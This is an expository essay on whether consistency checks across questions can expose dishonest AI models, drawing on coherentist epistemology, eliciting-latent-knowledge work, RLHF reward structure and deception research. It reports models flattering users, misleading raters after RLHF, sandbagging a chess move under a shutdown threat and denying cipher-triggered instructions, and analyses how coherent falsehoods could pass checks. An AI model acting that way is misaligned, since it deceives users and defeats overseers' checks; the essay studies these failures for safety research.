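Philosophers have long disagreed about whether coherence is evidence of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes coherentism as the view that a person is justified in believing something when it fits with the rest of what they believe. Laurence BonJour, who defended this view in 1985, held that justification applies first to the whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified because it belongs to a coherent system. A system is more coherent if its beliefs support one another in many ways, and less coherent if it contains unexplained anomalies or splits into parts that have little to do with each other. On that last criterion, a false story about the dark side of the moon would add little to the coherence of a reporter's answers about the vault.

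BonJour also argued that coherence points to truth. People keep acquiring beliefs they did not choose or infer, for instance by looking around a room. BonJour thought that if a system of beliefs keeps absorbing these and stays coherent for a long time, the best explanation is that it roughly matches reality. The hope that a dishonest model will eventually contradict itself under questioning rests on similar reasoning.

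The alternative systems objection is that any coherent system of beliefs could have equally coherent alternatives that are incompatible with it, and they cannot all be true. In *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, Olsson (2002) gives the example of a well-composed novel, which may be more coherent than reality but is usually not true. Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. Anchor questions have a similar role in training because they tie the answers to something outside the set.

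The philosopher C. I. Lewis compared coherence to agreement between witnesses. He thought agreement could strengthen testimony that already had some credibility, but could not create credibility from nothing. But BonJour thought that enough agreement between independent witnesses could establish the truth even if none of them was credible at the start.

*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* gives an example in which this is easy to calculate. Ten suspects, including Smith, are equally likely to have committed a crime. The table shows the chance that Smith did it after witnesses name him, under different assumptions about the witnesses. A slightly credible witness here names the culprit 20 percent of the time, twice the rate of guessing, and otherwise names one of the other nine at random.

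| Witnesses | After one names Smith | After two name Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Each guesses at random | 10% | 10% |
| Slightly credible and independent | 20% | 36% |
| Slightly credible, but the second repeats the first | 20% | 20% |
| Equally likely to have both seen the crime or to be guessing separately | 55% | 92% |
| Equally likely to have both seen the crime or to be repeating one random rumor | 55% | 55% |

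The numbers support Lewis when the witnesses are independent. Agreement among random guessers is no evidence of Smith's guilt, but five slightly credible witnesses who all name him would raise its probability to about 87 percent. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, accepts that witnesses need some individual credibility. He argues that coherentists can accept this too, because it doesn't imply that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs, which is what they deny.

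*Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* questions the assumption of independence instead. Standard arguments against coherentism assume that once we know whether Smith is guilty, one witness's statement doesn't change the probability of the other's. That is false for two witnesses who either both saw the crime or both guessed. If one names Smith and the other names someone else, they must be guessing, and the chance of Smith's guilt falls back to 10 percent. If both name him, it is 92 percent. Each statement is therefore evidence of Smith's guilt only if the other agrees with it.

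Even with credible sources, greater coherence does not always make a story more likely. Olsson discusses an example by Peter Klein and Ted Warfield in which a detective has strong evidence that Mr. Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding the twin makes the detective's beliefs more coherent, because it explains the conflicting testimony. It also makes them less likely to all be true, because each added claim that does not follow from the others could be false. A dishonest reporter that invents a maintenance visit to explain an odd entry in the door log makes its story more coherent in the same way.

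Olsson objects that Klein and Warfield calculate the probability of the claims in the abstract, when they should calculate it given that somebody actually believes the claims. The same applies to a model, because the rater wants to know how far to trust answers the model has actually given. Even given that somebody believes the claims, Olsson concludes, coherence is at best connected to truth in a very weak sense. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann consider information from independent, partially reliable sources. They prove that no coherence ranking based only on the probabilities of the claims guarantees that the more coherent set of claims deserves more confidence, all else being equal. A penalty that counts broken rules produces such a ranking when the rules depend only on what the answers say, so answers that break fewer rules are not necessarily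 more trustworthy.

### Are one network's answers independent witnesses?

Running a model separately on two questions keeps the runs from coordinating, as proofs with several provers require, but it does not make their answers independent. If the network learned in training to say what people believe about cameras, it will do so in both runs.

A truthful model takes all its answers from its world model, while the human simulator takes them from a person's picture of the world. To the extent that the person's picture is coherent, agreement between the answers does little to show which kind of model produced them, much as two witnesses might agree because they repeat the same rumor. Agreement would be very good evidence of truthfulness if the alternative were a model that made up each answer at random.

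Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let q be the probability, before any checks, that the model is truthful, and 1 − q the probability that it is rater-pleasing. Let t be the chance that a truthful model passes the checks, and p the chance that a rater-pleasing one does. Then:

$$P(\text{truthful} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{q\,t}{q\,t + (1-q)\,p}$$

Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of being truthful, and truthful models pass the check 95 percent of the time. If rater-pleasing models pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is truthful to about 83 percent. If training has taught rater-pleasing models to pass 95 percent of the time as well, that probability stays at 50 percent. A check may therefore be good evidence about a model that developers never trained on it, but lose its value once they reward models for passing.

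Christiano and colleagues hope to solve this problem by asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. A person expects that a diamond in the room now will probably still be there in a minute. The direct translator's answers fit that expectation because the predictor's model contains the same regularity. The human simulator's answers fit it largely because the simulator searches for explanations that a person would find consistent. If developers could trace the source of the consistency, they could discount the human simulator's. In 2021 this approach probably excited the researchers most, although they admitted that it was vague and that they had no good account of what a "reason" for consistency was.

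They also suggest a more practical way to use several witnesses. Developers would train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any one of them reported tampering. A reporter that says something alarming that a person would not have said is unlikely to be simulating a person, so developers should listen to it even if all the others disagree. This method would stop working if training rewarded any of the reporters for raising alarms or for being different.

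### The 2026 impossibility result

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee honesty. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what each variable depends on. The variables include facts about the world, the AI's answer and its reward. In one example, an AI receives weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and developers ask it whether the sun was shining. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so the reward cannot depend on it directly.

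By their definition, an AI is honest if it gives the answer it considers most likely, which corresponds to the truthful policy. The alternative is an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer the evaluator considers most likely. The evaluator can be a person or an automated system, and an answer scores 1 if it matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise.

Their first theorem is that if the AI can learn to predict the mistakes the evaluator makes during training, every AI that earns the maximum reward is an evaluation simulator. This is because repeating a predictable mistake earns more reward than correcting it. Random mistakes need not have this effect, since the AI can't predict them.

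The second theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. It later has to judge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Reporting the truth and predicting the engineer's label earn the same reward throughout training, and differ only on the subtle faults. If the training method doesn't favor one AI over another that performs equally well in training, it may produce an AI that does either.

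The theorem shows only that the method may produce a simulator, not how likely that is. It also assumes indifference, a condition the paper's abstract omits from its claim that no training strategy based on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest agent. Other assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice. For instance, the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so the AI never has to translate from a very different model of the world.

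Friedl and colleagues do not discuss checks across questions, and their reward scores one answer at a time. But a consistency penalty meets their requirement that the reward depend only on what developers observe, because developers can see all the answers. Their reasoning also extends to several questions if the list of answers counts as one long answer. When the evaluator is right about everything in training, the honest AI and the simulator give identical, consistent lists. Neither is penalized, so both still receive the same reward.

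A check can break the tie if developers also apply it to questions that the evaluator cannot judge. The simulator's answers to those questions might conflict with one another, as in the memory pattern example, and lose points. But unless the checks rule out every coherent falsehood, some dishonest policy whose answers do not conflict will still score as well as the honest one.

Consistency penalties do more to avoid the conclusion of the first theorem. The manager in the stock example makes a predictable mistake about sales, so scoring each answer separately guarantees a dishonest model. In case (a), a λ above 1 removes that guarantee by making the truth one of four sets of answers tied for best. In case (c), the anchor makes the truth the single best set. In case (b), the theorem's conclusion still holds because the manager's mistakes are consistent with each other.

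The second theorem applies only if training is indifferent among policies that earn the same reward. A preference for policies that need less computation could select the truthful one. But if the "look consistent game" needs less computation than honest translation, the same preference would select a coherent falsehood.

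## The case that raters rarely compare answers

A consistency penalty can rule out some falsehoods, but only if something in training compares the model's answers. In ordinary rating work, a rater judges one answer, or several candidate answers to one prompt, then moves on to the next task. If nobody compares the answers a model gives to different people, training doesn't penalize it for contradicting itself.

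### Why a contradiction costs nothing

Without a penalty, the total reward for a batch of questions is the sum of the per-answer rewards. Suppose the model can choose its answer to each prompt freely. No term in the sum can exceed the highest reward available for that prompt, so the total cannot exceed the sum of those maximums. The model reaches that total by picking the highest-scoring answer every time:

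$$\max_{y_1, \ldots, y_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i, y_i) \; = \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{y_i} r(x_i, y_i)$$

The right-hand side is n separate problems, so the best-scoring answer to one prompt doesn't depend on how the model answers the others. If two contradictory answers each score best on their own prompts, then giving both is optimal.

The penalty for straying from the reference model applies to one prompt at a time too. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, multiply it by a weight β. With a reward and a penalty of this kind, the best policy for each prompt is

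$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \; \propto \; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x. Suppose the reference model answers a yes-or-no question truthfully 80 percent of the time, whoever asks. An answer earns 1 if it matches what the asker believes and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.5. After training, an asker who believes the truth hears it about 97 percent of the time, while an asker who believes the falsehood hears the falsehood about 65 percent of the time. Training has turned a model that treated both askers alike into one that usually tells them opposite things. A larger β would preserve more of the original consistency, but only by making the ratings count for less.

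The model can tailor its answers only if the prompt gives some clue about the asker. Suppose all askers type the same question and 70 percent of them believe the falsehood. The false answer then earns 0.7 on average and the true one earns 0.3, so the best policy is to give everyone the same false answer. Per-answer rewards can therefore produce perfectly consistent answers. But if each asker also mentions what they believe, agreeing with them earns 1 every time, and the same rewards can produce contradictory answers.

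### What raters see

The InstructGPT paper describes a "bandit environment", a decision problem in which one choice has no effect on the next. The model receives a random customer prompt and writes a response, a reward model scores it, and the episode ends.

The ratings behind that reward model have the same limit. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine answers to one prompt at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model learns only from score differences within these pairs, so it would fit the ratings equally well if it scored every answer to one prompt five points higher. None of the ratings measure how an answer to one prompt fits with an answer to another.

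Raters may well notice that the candidate answers disagree. If three answers give one date for a battle and the fourth gives another, a careful rater might look up the date. But the candidates are alternatives for a single reply, so this check helps the rater judge that reply and doesn't compare what the model tells different people.

Raters also filled in a form about individual answers, marking, for instance, whether an answer made something up, gave harmful advice or expressed an opinion. The form had no item for whether an answer agreed with the model's other answers. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening passage with another prompt. This was a sensible way to avoid duplicates, but it would also have removed some closely related questions that a consistency check could have used.

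The method predates InstructGPT. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes raters comparing two or four samples at a time and warns that models are "incentivized to exploit" peculiarities of the labeling process.

OpenAI's more recent *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a process with the same structure. OpenAI rates the model's responses to a prompt using several reward signals, which cover whether the answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. Neither OpenAI account reports grading answers from separate conversations against each other. The 2025 list of signals ends with "and so on", so OpenAI may use others it did not describe, but a comparison across conversations would be an unusual omission from an article about a model that agreed with everyone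 too readily.

Replacing people with AI graders does not change this by itself. A grading model that receives one prompt, one answer and a rubric (a written list of criteria) can catch a contradiction within that answer, but not one between it and an answer the model never receives. A developer could give the model several conversations at once, and it could read them far faster than a person can, so the obstacle is how developers set up the grading, not how much human time it would take.

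Rating answers separately can still improve their accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of responses to tasks such as summarizing a given text, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3, the model they started from. In these tasks the prompt includes the text, so the rater can check each answer against it without comparing answers to one another.

### How carefully raters check

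Many questions have no such anchor, and even when evidence is available, raters may not have time to use it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Each saw a question, two possible answers, a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, which is too short for most people to read the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

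Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments on this task, and the other imitated general preferences between chatbot responses. Approval rose in every setting, but the correctness of the answers barely changed.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
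|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Less effort from the raters doesn't explain the decline. The readers used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540.

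After RLHF, some of the model's wrong answers were more convincing because they were more consistent. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators easily spotted. Afterward, its arguments for wrong answers tended to stick to one side. Raters do penalize contradictions they can see, and in this experiment that led to more consistent arguments for false answers. Wen and colleagues also made sure that no evaluator saw the same question twice, because a second look might improve their judgment, so no evaluator could compare the model's answers to the same question.

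A later replication casts doubt on the training result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the reading questions could not be answered from the text that remained. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. They reran the general-reward setting with a newer model, full stories for both the model and the reward model, and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original experiment.

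Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strongly this incentive affects models trained with ordinary RLHF. Their objection seems right to me only for the effect of training. The evaluators' judgments of the untrained model do not depend on that effect, and evaluators who had the passage in front of them still approved more than 40 percent of that model's wrong answers.

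Raters may not notice inconsistency even when they come across it. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with 50 online participants who compared pairs of AI responses. After each choice, they explained their reasons on a page that showed the response they had picked. Four times per participant, the page showed the rejected response instead. Participants objected to only 9 percent of these 200 swaps.

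One participant preferred an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with the name Lucifer. The next page showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this response as "specific and accurate".

Real rating software doesn't secretly swap answers, so the experiment does not mean that 91 percent of ratings are wrong. The participants also could not see the two responses side by side when they explained their choice, and 40 percent showed some awareness of the swaps, mostly without objecting at the time. Still, people who miss a conflict with a choice they made moments earlier are unlikely to notice one with an answer they rated last week.

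Working conditions probably make this worse. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a newspaper report on contractors who rate Google's AI products. One of them described completing dozens of tasks a day, with 10 minutes for each. In a survey by the Communications Workers of America, a labor union, more than half of the data workers who receive time estimates said these are often too short for accurate work. In the same survey, 87 percent said they regularly get tasks they aren't adequately trained for.

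Instructions can also discourage checking. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes guidelines for rating Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. Raters were told to rely on their current knowledge or a quick web search, and the guidelines included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." It is unclear how much this affected training. Google said in a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* that raters' feedback helps it measure its systems but does not directly affect its models.

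### Contradictions that survive training

If training doesn't penalize contradictions between conversations, some should remain in finished models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning eager to please the user. OpenAI wrote that the model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

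A model that validates whatever doubt a person raises will contradict itself when two people raise opposite doubts. OpenAI did not measure how often this happened, and its account is mostly about tone and emotional support, with little about factual answers. Ren and colleagues came closer to measuring it in the MASK results from the same year, where they counted cases in which a model under pressure contradicted the answers it gave when asked neutrally.

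Wu asked 13 AI models to choose the better of two responses, correctly named their choice, and then pressed them to change it. The median rate of giving in was 91.4 percent, even though the models could see their earlier choice in the conversation. These choices were preferences, which are easier to revise honestly than facts, and the models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

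Models also give different answers in different languages. In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models 150 factual questions in English and 30 other languages, then translated the answers into English to compare them. When asked about Mendel's laws of inheritance in English, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, listed three. In Hindi, it referred to two and explained them incorrectly.

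They split each answer into individual claims and scored each pair of answers by the share of each answer's claims that the other supported. GPT-4o had the highest average, 0.68 out of 1, and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest, 0.32. Scores varied widely by language. Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B scored 0.61 on Romance languages such as Spanish and 0.06 on Dravidian languages such as Tamil.

Answers can score low without conflicting. If an English answer contains ten claims and a Tamil answer correctly repeats four of them and adds nothing, the score is only about 0.57. Translation also lowers the score. When Gupta and colleagues translated English answers into ten other languages and back, the results scored between 0.86 and 0.94 against the originals. And if a model explains genetics badly in Hindi, the cause is probably weaker knowledge in Hindi, not an attempt to please Hindi speakers. The results show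 that training leaves inconsistencies in place, but not that ratings caused them.

Other evidence suggests models are fairly consistent without any reward for it. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) reports a study in which Jared Moore and colleagues asked several models 8,000 questions on 300 topics. They reworded questions, asked related ones, and translated them into Chinese, German and Japanese. Large models were "pretty consistent" overall, and sometimes more so than human participants. They were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

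This conflicts less with the language results than it first appears to. Moore and colleagues tested whether models took similar positions, which is easier than repeating the same facts, and they used only three languages besides English. Rewording a question also doesn't reveal what the asker hopes to hear, so it gives the model no reason to change its answer. A model could pass all these comparisons and still tailor its answers to people who state their opinions.

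Comparing answers would not expose every kind of misleading answer either. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports an experiment in which more than 80 percent of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF. In a marketplace scenario, the same training increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. Because true statements do not contradict one another and vague ones rarely contradict anything, a model that learned these habits could please its raters and still pass many consistency checks.

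### Comparisons that happen anyway

Raters do sometimes see many answers together when they judge long conversations. The prompt for the latest answer includes the model's earlier answers, and a contradiction can lower the score. This creates pressure for consistency, but only within the conversation, where the model can repeat its earlier answers, like a prover that receives both questions. The pressure also favors whatever the model said first. If the model began with a falsehood that suited the user, it can stay consistent by repeating the falsehood, although a rater might give it credit for an honest correction.

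Much feedback covers less than a whole conversation. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user who discovers a contradiction days after giving an answer a thumbs-up has already rewarded that answer.

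Memory features, which let a chatbot carry information from one conversation to the next, could help users compare answers over time. If the model told Ana last week that the diamond was safe, it can retrieve that answer and she can challenge it if the new one differs. But memory also gives the model information about what Ana believes. It may give her a consistent story over many months and give Ben a different one, and neither person's ratings would reveal the conflict. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that memory increases it in general.

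Ana and Ben could also talk to each other. Users who compare their experiences in public can put pressure on a developer even if no single rating does. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28 after users complained. OpenAI withdrew it even though its automated tests had looked good and the users in its small trial had seemed to like the model.

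That correction was quick, but the flattery was easy to catch because anyone could recognize it in a single conversation. To find a factual contradiction, two people would have to ask about the same thing and compare the replies. The complaints also led OpenAI to reject a finished model, which is much coarser feedback than a reward. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so public reaction could influence a handful of decisions, while training adjusts the model after every batch of ratings. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releasing a model. Such tests could compare answers given to different people, which would put some pressure on developers to train models that pass, even if the reward still scored one answer at a time.

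The separability argument assumes that the model can choose each answer freely, and the most serious challenge to it is that this may be false. A lookup table with one entry per prompt could choose freely, but a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that improves one answer also affects others. If the network has learned a fact in a form that many answers depend on, it may be easier for it to report the fact to everyone than to learn when to deny it. If this happens often, it would explain the Stanford results without any reward for consistency.

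Larger models also tended to answer more consistently across languages. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the average consistency score rose from 0.32 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 0.49 for the 70-billion-parameter one, and from 0.39 to 0.49 between two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The exception was Google's Gemini 2.0, whose larger version scored 0.64 and smaller version 0.65. The two Llama models also came from different releases, so size may not explain all of the difference between them.

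Shared weights can spread a tendency to please people as easily as a tendency to report facts. "Agree with the person asking" is a short rule that applies to every topic, and a network that learns it on a few topics may follow it on all the others. Whether the network learns that rule or the truthful one depends partly on how hard it is to keep the resulting answers consistent.

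## How hard it is to keep a false story straight

The case for consistency checks depends on the assumption that false answers take more work to keep consistent than true ones. Psychologists have tested this by asking some people to lie and others to tell the truth, then comparing their statements. More recently, AI researchers have started interviewing language models in a similar way.

### Rehearsed lies and honest memory

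Experiments give little support to the belief, common among both the public and legal professionals, that inconsistency is a sign of lying. *The devil is in the detail* (Hudson, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) summarizes earlier research as showing that truth-tellers are no more consistent than liars over several interviews. Lawyers nonetheless point out contradictions to discredit witnesses.

In 1999 the psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall proposed an explanation called the repeat versus reconstruct hypothesis. Liars know that a contradiction could expose them, so they settle on a story and repeat it. Truth-tellers just try to remember what happened. People partly reconstruct an event each time they remember it, so honest accounts lose some details and gain others. The liars' extra care can make their accounts as consistent as honest ones, or more so, even though truth-tellers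 have the advantage of having been there.

In a 2002 experiment, Granhag and Strömwall showed participants a staged violent incident and interviewed them three times over 11 days. Half told the truth, and half lied to protect the attackers. Nobody directly contradicted an earlier statement, and liars repeated and left out about the same proportion of details as truth-tellers. Liars added more new details in later interviews, but in a 2003 experiment about a shared lunch, truth-tellers added more.

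Interviewing two people separately doesn't help much to expose a lie if they have already agreed on a story. In 1994, Wagenaar and Dalderop sent six pairs of people to a zoo and asked six other pairs to invent a visit. The partners who invented a visit agreed with each other more than the partners who had gone. Twelve pairs is a small sample, but the 2003 lunch experiment produced the same pattern.

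Researchers summarize such results with a diagnostic value, the rate of consistent details among truth-tellers divided by the rate among liars. Across experiments published up to 2013 that counted details, the value for consistency ranged from 0.5, in the zoo experiment, to 2.0. If a statement starts with an even chance of being true, a value of 2.0 raises that chance to 67 percent, and a value of 0.5 lowers it to 33 percent. A properly conducted eyewitness identification has a value of about 15, which would raise an even chance to 94 percent.

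In some experiments, inconsistency was a better sign of lying, with values between 4.0 and 8.4. But those experiments either automated the questioning or made the interview unusually demanding, for example by asking people to describe their route backward.

### Questions that liars don't expect

People can only rehearse answers to questions they anticipate. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) interviewed pairs of people, each person separately, about a lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs had eaten there, and the others had invented the lunch. Lying pairs agreed with each other as well as truthful pairs did about what they had done in the restaurant, but they contradicted each other more often than truthful pairs did when asked where they had sat in relation to the front door or who had finished eating first.

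*Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, a 2016 review, reports 60 to 80 percent accuracy in telling lying pairs from truthful ones with such questions. It also cites several experiments with similar results, and one in which truthful people were more consistent than liars even on questions the liars expected.

A made-up example shows how a few unexpected questions can separate liars from truthful people. An interviewer questions two people separately, asking each the same five questions with two possible answers. Honest people sometimes misremember, so a truthful pair agrees on each question 90 percent of the time. Two liars who guess at random agree half the time. The interviewer believes any pair that agrees on at least four of the five questions.

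| Who answers | Agreement on one question | Agreement on at least four of five |
|---|---|---|
| Two truthful people | 90% | 92% |
| Two liars guessing at random | 50% | 19% |
| Two copies of one model with the same favorite guess | 82% | 78% |

The last row assumes that all copies of a model have the same most likely guess and that each copy gives it 90 percent of the time, so questioning the copies separately reveals much less than questioning two people separately would. More specific questions with many possible answers help only if the copies don't tend to give the same guess to those too.

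A change of format can also disrupt a rehearsed story. In *Drawing on Liars' Lack of Cognitive Flexibility* (2012), Leins, Fisher and Vrij describe an experiment in which participants either carried out tasks in a room, such as turning on a radio, or only claimed to have done so. Each participant described the room twice, each time in words or in a drawing. Truth-tellers were more consistent overall, and the gap was larger when the two reports were in different formats. Someone who has seen a room can draw or describe it from the same memory, while a liar who has prepared a description still has to work out the drawing.

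*Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016) combined several of these methods. Innocent participants did a few harmless tasks. Guilty participants committed a mock crime instead, and could then ask an experimenter for as much information about the tasks as they wanted. Interviewers asked everyone specific questions about the tasks, such as the color of an office door, and told them to answer quickly. A week later they repeated the interview without warning.

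Consistency between the two interviews classified about 70 percent of participants correctly. This rose to over 90 percent when the measure also included evasive answers, such as "I don't remember". Evasion lets a liar avoid contradictions, so checking only for contradictions misses part of the evidence. But penalizing every "I don't know" would be a bad rule for AI training, because it would also punish a truthful model for admitting ignorance.

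The interviewers in that experiment were right only 54 percent of the time, even though the answers contained the information they needed. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) found a similar gap. Ten trained doctoral students interviewed 120 people about a task that involved going around a university campus, which half of the interviewees had not done. Unexpected questions didn't raise the interviewers' accuracy above chance, but they helped people who read the transcripts afterward, particularly when the questions were about places and times.

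The same gap appears across many experiments. Parkhouse and Ormerod cite a meta-analysis in which demanding interview methods, including unexpected questions, were 71 percent accurate, compared with 56 percent for standard interviews. When Levine and colleagues re-examined the data, they found that the 71 percent combined statistical classifications of the answers, which were right 78 percent of the time, with human judgments, which were right 62 percent of the time. Software that compares every answer in an AI's training run would be more like the statistical classifier, so the poor performance of live interviewers is only weak evidence against automated consistency checks.

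### Evidence that the liar doesn't know about

Anchor questions have a close equivalent in the Strategic Use of Evidence, a police method in which the interviewer holds back evidence until the suspect has given a full account. Suppose someone stole a wallet from a briefcase, and the police have found a suspect's fingerprints on the briefcase. An innocent person who moved it while looking for something else will probably mention that. A thief may claim they never touched it, which the fingerprints contradict.

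Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested this in 2006 with 82 police trainees, who each interviewed a person suspected of a mock theft. The 41 trainees who had learned the method judged 85 percent of cases correctly, compared with 56 percent for the rest. In an earlier experiment by the same group, disclosing the evidence at the start removed the difference between liars and truth-tellers, because liars could adapt their stories to it. An anchor question in AI training could lose its value in the same way if the model can tell which answers the rater can verify.

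A liar can change their story once the evidence comes out, but the new version may conflict with the old one. *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, a doctoral thesis, concludes that suspects' tactics against interviewers may fail, or may preserve one kind of consistency while undermining another, and so recommends considering all the kinds together. Similarly, it is harder to score well with false answers when a model's reward depends on consistency with known facts, its earlier answers and other copies' answers than when it depends on only one of these.

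Most of the evidence on people comes from students who lied because a researcher asked them to and had little to lose. Real suspects may prepare more carefully and may also be more nervous. So the experiments are better evidence of which questions liars find hard than of how often real interviewers would catch them.

### Asking a model again

Unlike a human suspect, a language model starts each conversation without any record of the previous ones, unless the developer has given it a memory feature. It can't remember the story it told, so it has to produce a compatible one from its training and the new prompt. This may be easy if the question is the same, because the most likely answer is usually the same both times. It is harder when a different question concerns the same facts.

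*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's most recent study of lying in models. The researchers collected about 200,000 examples of true and false statements from eight families of models. They identified possible lies as Ren and colleagues did, by checking whether a model's answers under pressure contradicted its neutral answers. In a further test, they asked the model whether it was sure.

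In one example, the prompt told a model playing chess that it would be shut down if its rating rose above 1200. The model chose an inferior move and stood by that move when the user asked whether it was the best available. Without the threat, a model found the right move in the same position.

The contradiction test also flagged innocent changes. A hint about the user's opinion sometimes changed an answer at random, toward the user's view or away from it, and the researchers' first labels counted many of these changes as lies. When they had GPT-5 review the cases with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed. Models can therefore contradict themselves without deceiving, as honest people with unreliable memories do, and a penalty on every contradiction would punish these innocent changes as well as deception.

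Pressure mattered more than model size. When a prompt gave models a reason to hide an ability, every model tested lied in more than 76 percent of cases, while in the settings about agreeing with users the rate stayed below about 32 percent. Overall, Qwen3-235B lied less often than the smaller Qwen3-80B (20.1 percent of cases versus 23.8 percent), but OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model lied more often than the 20-billion-parameter version (41.7 percent versus 25.6 percent).

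### Do models admit it?

Hopkins and colleagues then asked the models whether they had lied. They measured the results with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher lie score than a randomly chosen true statement. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. Google's Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the question, and smaller models scored near chance.

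Models did better when the question was about another AI's transcript than when it was about their own last answer. They did worst in the ordinary chat format, where they sometimes repeated the lie. One explanation is that a model playing a role stays in character while the conversation that set up the role continues, and that quoting the transcript in a new prompt takes the model out of the role. Cross-examination in AI debate similarly puts the question to a copy of the model that hasn't heard the objection.

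In an earlier Anthropic study, *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) found the same difference in five settings. Two settings used the publicly released Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the other three used Claude models trained to lie or hide something. One of the trained models had learned to obey instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing about them. When asked what an encrypted instruction meant, it said it wasn't aware of one, although it would follow such instructions in other conversations. An overseer who could read the cipher could use those conversations to disprove the denial.

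When the researchers quoted the models' statements back to them and asked whether they were false, the average AUROC was 0.82. It rose to 0.88 with extra training on honest answers about unrelated subjects. So learning to tell a lie didn't reliably teach a model to defend it in another context. Wang and colleagues take this as some evidence that lies which hold up across many contexts "may not easily arise by default". They also note that they made little effort to train a model to lie this way, so their result can't show how hard that would be.

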